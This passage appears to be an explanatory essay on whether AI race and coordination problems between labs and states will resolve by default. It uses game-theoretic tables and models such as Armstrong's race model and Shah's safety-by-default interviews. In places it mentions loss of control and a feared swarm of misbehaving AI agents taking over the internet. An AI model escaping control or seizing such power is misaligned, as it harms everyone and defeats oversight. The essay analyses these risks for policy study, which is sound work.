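# Will AI coordination problems be solved by default, and what is work on them worth?

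## What it means for AI coordination to be solved by default

A few companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Several of the people who run these companies think AI development would be safer if everyone slowed down, but none of them wants to slow down alone. This is a coordination problem, meaning that every party would prefer an outcome that none can secure alone. Companies, governments and the public may solve it by default, as a result of looking after their own interests. It may also stay unsolved unless some people deliberately work on it, in which case it matters a good deal how much they can achieve.

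A conversation in Davos in January 2026 between Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, illustrates the coordination problem. They were discussing how soon AI would match people at every mental task. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis guessed five to ten years and thought a somewhat slower pace might be good, though it "would require some coordination". Amodei thought it possible in one to two years and said he preferred Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement "where they slow down and we slow down" was very hard to get. On another panel that week, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country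 joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

Amodei also said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. So he considered coordination with Hassabis nearly solved and coordination with China very hard.

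### Several problems under one name

The mildest of these problems is that rival companies may spend too little on safety. Testing a model, securing it against theft and studying whether it does what its developers intend all take money and staff that could go into making the next model more capable. A company that fears falling behind will be tempted to skimp. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues), a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, treated this corner-cutting as a primary concern. Solving the problem doesn't require anyone to stop building AI, and a company can start on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its competitors did.

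Speed is a harder case. Companies can race, developing capabilities as fast as possible whatever the state of safety, or they can pace themselves, developing capabilities only as fast as safety work and institutions can keep up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, describes each company and each country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. A full pause requires more than pacing does. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Amodei supports pacing but rejects a pause, so a poll of "people who want to slow AI down" would group together some people who want different things.

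Governments might agree on limits to what anyone may build, or only on what to do when something goes wrong. The second is much easier. Neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up any lead to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House took steps towards one with China in September 2026, which Amodei (2026) applauded in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Limits are harder to agree on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the US Treasury's view from the same month: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

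Other coordination problems don't require anyone to slow down. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses the danger that AI systems from different developers, each faithful to its owner, will bargain and fail disastrously. To prevent this, the developers would have to agree beforehand on compatible designs.

Evidence about one of these problems may be very weak evidence about another. If companies match each other's safety budgets, that is only a weak reason to expect two governments to accept limits on training. Similarly, a hotline could work while the race continues without restraint.

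### Two games

Game theory has two simple models of why parties who want the same thing may fail to get it. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. The tables use invented numbers for what each outcome is worth to the developers. In each cell, the first number is the value to A and the second is the value to B.

**Table 1. A prisoner's dilemma**

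| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Table 2. A stag hunt**

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in the payoff to a developer that races while the other slows, which is 5 in Table 1 and 2 in Table 2.

In Table 1, if B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, since the table is symmetrical. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Joint racing is the only equilibrium here, because from any other cell at least one developer gains by switching to racing. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which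 is any game in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

In Table 2, each developer does best by matching the other. If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same is true for B, so joint slowing and joint racing are both equilibria, and the mixed cells are not. A third equilibrium, in which both choose at random, makes little difference to the argument. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone, and who go after the stag only if they trust one another to stay at their posts.

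How much A must trust B before slowing depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. Slowing is then worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is worth −4 instead of the 0 in Table 2, slowing is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and is better only when *p* is above five sixths. The game is still a stag hunt and joint slowing is still an equilibrium, but two developers who each think the other is 70 per cent likely to slow will now race, and each will be right to do so given what it believes.

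What counts as a solution depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone must watch for cheating and punish it for as long as the agreement lasts, because the incentive to cheat never goes away. Repeated play can provide some of this enforcement if each side can respond to the other's defection by defecting in a later round. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that in a stag hunt, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once both sides are sure of each other. The difficulty is in becoming sure, and therefore in verification, the means by which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement. Both games are coordination problems in the broad sense, but some writers, including the Center on Long-Term Risk, reserve the term "coordination game" for games like the stag hunt, where an agreement enforces itself.

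AI developers who say they would slow down if they were sure the others would are in a stag hunt, if they mean it. Press accounts often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) did, but in a prisoner's dilemma a developer who was sure the others would slow down would race and win. The two can look identical from outside because in both, everyone may race and regret it.

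Some situations that resemble these contain no coordination problem. In the game called Deadlock, both developers prefer joint racing to joint slowing. Anyone who thinks a slowdown would forfeit cures and economic growth for little gain in safety sees the AI race roughly this way. In the opposite game, Harmony, each developer does best by slowing down, regardless of what the other does. In the basic model of the essay on the prisoner's dilemma, this happens only if building the technology is certain to end in disaster.

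### What "by default" leaves out

"By default" can mean that a problem goes away without anyone trying to solve it. The Center on Long-Term Risk sketches how this might happen with AI systems that bargain badly, even if nobody is thinking about preventing a catastrophe. Two laboratories might see their early products clash and adjust each one until the conflicts stopped, without a theory of what had gone wrong. They might instead both install the same third-party negotiating software because it performed best, or build a single system together because that was faster.

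The phrase can also mean that the problem gets solved without *extra* work by people motivated by long-term risk. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used this sense in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview from August 2019. He gave an "extremely rough" 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, "even without any additional intervention from current longtermists". (Longtermists are people who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future.) His forecast was about AI systems with bad goals, not races between companies, but the same sense of "by default" can be applied to coordination. Under this definition, a problem solved by default may still take a great deal of work by engineers, regulators and anyone else who notices it and wants it fixed.

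Suppose American and Chinese diplomats negotiate a treaty that limits the training of new models. On the first reading, the solution was deliberate, because the diplomats worked for years to reach it. On the second reading, it still came by default if their governments would have sent them to negotiate anyway. Someone deciding whether to leave her job for verification research needs the second reading, because she wants to know whether the treaty would have been reached without her. How hard the diplomats worked doesn't tell her that unless her own work would have changed their chances of success.

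A problem is solved by default if what companies, governments and publics would do anyway solves it in time. This can include deliberate effort, which is work done to bring coordination about, such as diplomacy, verification research, advocacy or institution-building. The work diplomats would do anyway, for example, is part of the default. Only effort added to what would happen anyway falls outside it.

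"Anyway" is ambiguous, however, because people who worry about long-term risk have already influenced the views of the companies of 2026. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain took part in the 2018 meeting on coordinating on advanced AI that Duettmann and colleagues wrote up. Amodei describes Anthropic itself as an attempt to pull its rivals towards safer practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he likens the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Someone choosing a career now can count all of this as part of the default, since it will go on whether or not she joins. But it makes the companies' behaviour poor evidence of whether self-interest alone restrains them, because some people were deliberately pushing them towards safety. The default also depends on other people's plans. If everyone who might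 have worked on the problem decides that it will take care of itself, the forecast they relied on is no longer true.

People can be optimistic about the default outcome and still work on the problem. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said he saw no particularly compelling argument that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He still works on preventing that outcome, and now leads Google DeepMind's team for the safety and alignment of advanced AI.

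### How solved, and by when

Coordination comes in degrees. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. This was a joint declaration of preference, a weak form of coordination. In November, six states and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris that commits the companies to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories and notes the absence of the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta. How anyone will enforce the promises remains unclear. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that by the end of November Anthropic had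 also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. It still found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September declarations.

Whether any of this counts as a solution depends on the problem. The Paris declaration might help somewhat to establish common safety practices, but it falls far short of the conditions Anthropic set out for an agreement on pace. The main competitors would have to be part of such an agreement and able to check on one another. A partial agreement can even make matters worse if the careful parties slow down and the careless ones take the lead.

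To count as a solution, coordination must also come before a catastrophe does. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncontrolled race carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and that a treaty is certain to end the danger eventually. If the treaty comes after one year, the chance of a catastrophe before then is 5 per cent. If it comes after three, the chance is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). Someone could therefore be right that the world will eventually coordinate and still overlook most of the risk.

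Amodei worried in June 2026 that early policy measures were "at least a year out of step" with the technology. By September he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet. These guesses from one executive could easily be wrong, but if they are even roughly right, a process that would produce a sound treaty in ten years would come too late to count as a default solution. The deadline can also be pushed back. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on safety research. A modest slowdown might therefore be worth having mainly because it gives everyone time to agree on something better.

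### Who expects what

The most pessimistic position is that coordination is close to hopeless. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium in the early phase around superintelligence seemed "extremely unstable". The essay itself argues that if each side fears disaster enough, its best response to the other's restraint is to show restraint too, so self-interest could sustain an agreement. Other optimists rely on customers, courts and company policy, or expect more capable AI to find and police bargains that people cannot. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, rejects the premise. Ya Libnan reports that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a set of rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think that the world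 may need the option of slowing down and does not yet have the tools to do it, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

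## The case that competition makes coordination intractable

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and China won't agree to slow down AI development together. He expects that a government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also understand how much power it offers, and will fear coming second. He holds this view even though he thinks people could lose control of very advanced AI, and that developers may have to delay for months at critical moments to make it safe.

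### Why an agreement might not hold

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to take over AI research, with each generation building a better one faster. This "intelligence explosion" would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. A government with superintelligence could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the country that is behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could disable them.

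Aschenbrenner concludes that "breakout" would be too easy if two rival governments agreed to stop short of superintelligence. Each would still have the chips and researchers to start again, and a lead of a few months might settle the contest permanently. He sees two strong motives for breaking the agreement, the advantage of winning and the fear that the rival will win first. If the advantage would tempt even a country that fully trusts its rival, this is a prisoner's dilemma. It is a stag hunt if only the fear matters, and better verification could then help. Aschenbrenner also notes that governments have done badly at climate treaties, which seem to him a much easier problem. He limits his claim to a tight race in the early phase around superintelligence.

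Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an "AI safetyist" as possible, made a related argument in 2026, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Countries can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could retaliate. Ash thinks superintelligence allows nothing similar. If safety advocates are right about its power, building it and "firing" it are the same action. A country that keeps its promise not to build it could not retaliate if a rival built it in secret and kept tolerable control of the result. So Ash thinks restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom well above 50 per cent. The essay replies that the threshold is lower for anyone who considers doom much worse than victory is good.

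Ash's argument depends heavily on secrecy. A rival that learned of the project could sabotage it before it was finished, and the threat of sabotage might deter a builder much as the threat of retaliation does. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a regime of this kind, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But it would work only while frontier AI needed large data centres that a rival could find and disable, and better algorithms may eventually remove that need.

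Some pessimists think the race over AI stems from a broader political conflict. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank, argues that the US and China want fundamentally different world orders and compete over AI because it gives them the power to shape one. If so, even a well-designed treaty won't remove the motive to race.

### A race between teams that can't agree

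*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models mathematically how the fear of losing affects safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI, and the winner's AI either works safely or causes a disaster for everyone. Two teams, A and B, are enough to illustrate it.

Each team has a *capability*, how fast it could develop the AI if it took no precautions. Each also chooses a *safety level* between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. *Enmity* (*e*) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*,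 so it doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0 and considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose A has a capability of 0.6, B has 0.5, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. If A chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Letting A win would then be worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to B. But B could overtake A by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a nearly 0.3 chance of a safe victory. B would prefer to overtake, so A would lose the race if it chose a safety level of 0.4.

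More generally, let *d* be A's lead in capability and *s* its safety level. Letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to B, and overtaking A is worth almost *s* − *d*, so B does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The highest safety level A can choose without being overtaken is therefore its lead divided by B's enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the example this is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. In equilibrium A wins at that level, B follows so closely that A would lose if it took any more care, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If A's lead were 0.4, the chance would be 20 per cent. If instead B's enmity were 0.1, A could be completely safe and still win.

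Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's progress. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, even its own, both choose a safety level of one half. At that level, a small cut *x* raises a team's chance of winning by about *x*, and half of wins are safe, so its chance of a safe win rises by about *x*/2. But the cut also makes a win less safe by *x*, and the team wins half the time, so that chance falls by about *x*/2 as well. Neither team gains by changing its choice, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead. The average gap between two such numbers is one third, so the average risk is about 67 per cent. Teams that know they are nearly level also know how small a cut would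 put them ahead, so they undercut each other until they have almost no safety left.

This may not apply to races that last for years, so it may be less of a problem than it looks for anyone who wants AI developers to be more open with one another. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to undercut each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold. They find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, perhaps because a firm can't respond to a breach it can't see.

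The teams in Armstrong's model also can't negotiate with or punish each other. The model therefore supports the pessimists' account of what happens without coordination, but it isn't evidence that coordination would fail.

### Winning as the alternative

If rivals won't slow down together, Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to build a healthy lead and give up part of it when safety requires, for example by waiting six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. A two-year lead would be long enough for this, unlike a two-month lead. He also wants the leading laboratories to lock down their research, because he thinks China could otherwise steal the algorithms or a trained model and catch up at once. He expects China could manufacture adequate chips, and China adds electricity capacity much faster than the US.

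Aschenbrenner expects some international coordination eventually, but on the winner's terms. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the US offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power. Amodei proposed something similar in a 2024 essay quoted by Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis. A coalition of democracies would deny its adversaries chips, achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at nearly all mental tasks. On this view, securing laboratories or tightening chip controls is more useful than drafting a treaty between equals.

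In Armstrong's model, a longer lead increases safety. However, safety depends on the lead divided by the follower's enmity, and a country that openly seeks permanent military superiority is likely to raise that enmity by making its rival more afraid of losing. If the lead and the enmity both double, safety stays the same. A long lead may also be hard to get. According to Mateusz, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model almost as good as OpenAI's o1 within weeks of o1's release.

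### Would the winner dominate?

The pessimists' case depends mainly on the premise that the winner gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. Without such a lead, a country that fell behind because its rival cheated could hope to recover.

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to such an advantage. A country that wants to disarm a nuclear power safely has to find and disable almost every warhead, because a few surviving warheads are enough to retaliate. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers speculative methods, such as miniature drones that jam missile launchers with small explosions, but argues that these would probably miss some launchers and leave dozens of warheads. It also notes that a country can protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by disconnecting them from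 outside networks. Contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. One of them, the political scientist James Fearon, argues that countermeasures could defeat disarming attacks even if a superintelligence planned them.

The best reply is that nobody can list the weapons a superintelligence might invent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to be unsure whether nuclear deterrence would survive, but it falls well short of justifying Aschenbrenner's confidence that it wouldn't.

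It is also doubtful whether any country could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that there may be no single decisive step in capability. A country whose AI had reached level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower can also learn from the leader's models, steal them or sabotage the leader's data centres. But an intelligence explosion could widen a gap of one level to fifteen before the follower had time to steal anything, and AI might also help the leader protect its secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that their reasons are inconclusive, but answer that a country has an advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, which is least likely when progress is fastest.

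Model theft has mixed effects on safety. It makes winning less valuable, because a winner whose models are stolen can't dominate for long, and rivals who expect this have less to fear from losing. But it also shrinks the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety. In Armstrong's model, theft therefore reduces both the lead and the enmity, and the risk can rise or fall.

An overwhelming military lead might not let a country dominate others. Even if some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage, Mateusz doubts that the US could build it soon enough to matter. He points out that the US was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from the 1991 Gulf War, but the coalition needed only to destroy an army in that war, while after 2003 the US tried to remake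 a country.

Aschenbrenner would probably reply that robotic soldiers and police could make occupation much easier. More simply, he could reply that a government has reason to fear losing the race if it believes its rival could destroy its ability to resist, even if it doubts that the rival could then run the country. Mateusz's examples are therefore better evidence that victory would disappoint the winner than that losing would be tolerable.

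### Whether winning is worth the danger

Even if the winner would dominate, racing might be too dangerous to be worth it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue this with a series of payoff tables. Table 3 gives one country's payoffs, and the other country's are the mirror image. Only the order of the numbers matters.

**Table 3. How the payoffs change in *Against racing to AGI***

| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
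|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race makes catastrophes more likely | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation makes restraint safer and more rewarding | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top two rows are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, racing alone is worth no more than joint restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still the safer bet, because a country loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains if its rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only in the last row, where they raise the value of joint restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks from AI and perhaps the risk of war. A pessimist who doubts that cooperation can work has no reason to accept that value.

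They could have reached a stag hunt by assuming less. A country that races alone can still lose control of its own AI, so the risk of catastrophe should lower the payoff to racing alone as well as to racing together. Any such reduction in the 3 in the third row makes joint restraint better than racing alone. The pessimist then has to argue that the risk is too small to cancel the prize, which is harder for someone who, like Aschenbrenner, considers the risk extreme.

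Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which races out of fear may cause the race it fears. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 they argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments invested little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. Rendall and his colleagues still judged in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner counters that China will make an extraordinary effort once its leaders see what is at stake, and that planning on anything else would be reckless.

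In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the racers' assumptions and argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China should regard an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. China might attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. Spying could help China keep up and so reduce its temptation to attack, but then the US would lose its lead. Good security would protect that lead but give China more reason to attack.

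China might not strike. Rendall and his colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But this doesn't help the case for racing much. Katzke and Futerman note that if Chinese leaders don't see the importance of superintelligence, they aren't racing to build it, and the US has no need to hurry. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race, but then it would have to be close behind, and the US would have no time to spare for safety.

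Loss of control raises a similar difficulty. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead is likely to become decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. Aschenbrenner answers that a country with a healthy lead can pause to develop them. This works if the lead is already large when the rapid improvement begins and the country does pause. Katzke and Futerman also warn that the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence could overthrow their own government, a danger that a longer lead over China does not reduce.

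The best counterexample to the paper's conclusion comes from the paper itself. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if the US holds back. Suppose it also considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because that is the smaller risk. An agreement would change its mind only by bringing the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 per cent.

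Katzke and Futerman think a modest amount of trust would be enough, because both sides would gain so much from joint restraint. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. But if being left behind means domination, 0 is too high. If the payoff is −30 instead, and each side in a joint race has an even chance of getting 2 or −30, racing together is worth an average of −14. The country should then hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than two in three. The belief that the winner will dominate therefore makes an agreement more valuable, but also increases the trust it requires.

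### If the lead is large but not decisive

If a large lead in AI didn't let a country dominate, it could still improve that country's bargaining position or its chances in a war. But breakout would be less frightening, because the other country could resume its own programme and impose sanctions while it caught up. It would then have the means of retaliation that Ash says it lacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum even say that there would be no race in the strict sense, because there would be no finish line.

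A country with such a lead might also make little use of it. Mateusz notes that the US did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s, when it was far ahead, or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s. He doubts that the US would attack China to stop it from catching up in AI. Advocates of racing can reply that the point of the lead is to keep China from having one. That argument supports staying roughly level with China much more strongly than it supports racing regardless of safety.

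However, a government that wrongly expects the winner to dominate will still behave as the pessimists predict. Rendall and his colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mateusz describes an outcome like the Cold War, in which both sides arm themselves with AI and neither gains an advantage.

AI could also greatly destabilise civilisation without making any country dominant, so a smaller prize for winning the race doesn't imply a smaller danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest to be first. If the winner gains less, the contest matters less, but an impatient developer that bears only part of the harm from a disaster will still go too fast.

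## The case that self-interest will bring restraint

A company or government that loses control of its AI will suffer along with everyone else. Some researchers therefore expect developers to hold back once they see the danger, because they want to survive. This motive doesn't depend on goodwill, so it could work even between hostile countries.

### What Shah meant by "default"

In 2019, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Paul Christiano, Ernest Davis, Adam Gleave, Robin Hanson and Rohin Shah. Bergal (2020) writes in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that all five seemed to expect AI to improve gradually. Christiano, Gleave and Shah also expected people to fix problems as they found them.

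Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called Shah's estimate of 90 per cent unusually large. Shah gave it for a hypothetical world in which the AI safety field vanishes, but its past work remains, and so do conscientious AI researchers who were not influenced by the effective altruism movement. He thought people there would still "notice failures and correct them". He first said 80 to 90 per cent, and worried that 90 was far too confident.

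The 90 per cent includes cases where rivals race recklessly and humanity survives because AI turns out to be easy to control, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that rivals will coordinate. When an interviewer suggested that competition would push developers ahead despite safety failures, Shah said this seemed "somewhat untrue" to him. He thought that even if the US and China believed the first to build AGI would "win the universe", each would consider extinction worse than losing, and that this would make them significantly more careful.

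A few months later, Shah stated the argument more precisely in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020). A developer that races a little faster gains a little more power over the future and adds a little to the risk of extinction. Shah considered this a bad trade for each developer, so in equilibrium they would all be cautious.

This assumes that a small increase in speed brings only a small increase in power. In Armstrong's model, a team that is almost level with its rival can go from losing to winning by cutting its precautions very slightly. Shah conceded that he would worry more if a little more racing made a decisive strategic advantage much more likely. He also guessed that the chance of doom would be 70 per cent or more if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week. In December 2025 he told Wiblin that he expected the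 intelligence explosion to take years from the first automated AI researchers. But he expected governance to fall behind, even if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. His optimism about engineers fixing faults therefore doesn't easily extend to governments reaching agreements.

Shah's main example of people correcting faults was the large amount of fairness research done after AI systems were found to be treating some groups unfairly. Developers kept deploying the systems while they did this research, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is decent evidence that developers repair their products, but it is little evidence about whether they would stop deploying them, which they might have to do if a fault could kill everyone. Bergal thought a major point of dispute was whether developers would fix such faults or just hack around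 them and redeploy. She also thought economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to answer such questions.

### When disaster outweighs victory

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for when self-interest favours restraint. In its model, two countries each choose once whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing changes and both get 0. If the first country to build it keeps control, that country gains *W* and its rival loses *W*. The first to build loses control with probability *p*, causing a disaster in which each country loses *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

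Table 4 gives the resulting payoffs. The last two columns set *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, so disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good.

**Table 4. What each outcome is worth to one country**

| Outcome | Value | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −*pD* | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It holds back alone | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −1.4 | −2.6 |

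Building alone is better than joint restraint only if the expected gain from victory, (1 − *p*)*W*, is greater than the expected loss from disaster, *pD*. The risk *p* must therefore be below *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10 per cent when *D* is nine times *W*. With that ratio, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 5 per cent and a stag hunt at 20 per cent. Hunter Ash's threshold of 50 per cent is correct only for someone who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good.

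The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose the race, because a country can't lose if it builds alone or if both hold back. So fear of domination can't turn this stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But at 20 per cent, both countries building is still an equilibrium, since each gets −1.8 by building and would get −2.6 by holding back alone. With the numbers in the table, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44 per cent likely to do the same. As in Katzke and Futerman's example, a worse defeat would raise that threshold.

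The required trust is also high when the risk is only just above the crossover, so an agreement is possible there but not easy. At a risk of 12 per cent, and with defeat as bad as first assumed, a country should hold back only if it is at least 81 per cent confident in its rival.

The essay argues that the people who run AI companies already fear disaster enough that cooperating with China makes sense for them. Amodei and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. These statements are weak evidence for the argument, because 10 per cent is the crossover when *D* is nine times *W*, and nobody knows what ratio these men have in mind. One reader commented that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age. If that doubled *W* and left *D* unchanged,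 the crossover would rise to 18 per cent.

A self-interested government can also accept a lot of danger. With the original numbers, it would still build alone at a 9 per cent risk of disaster. Many of the people it endangered would live in countries that would gain nothing if it won.

Using a single *p* for every case also ignores the fact that a country with no rival could take its time, so building alone might be much safer than racing. Suppose the risk is 12 per cent in a race but 5 per cent for a country that builds alone. Building alone is then worth 0.5, more than the 0 from joint restraint. If the rival builds, joining the race is worth −1.08 and holding back −1.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the risk in a race is above the crossover. A country's temptation to break an agreement depends on the risk of building alone, which may be smaller than the risk people have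 in mind when they call a race reckless. However, a country that cheated in secret would probably hurry for fear of discovery, and so might not be much safer.

### When one country is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review, consider rivals of unequal strength. Each of two states either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races towards superintelligence. Four variables decide what it should do:

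- The *capability gap* is the frontrunner's lead over the other state, the laggard.
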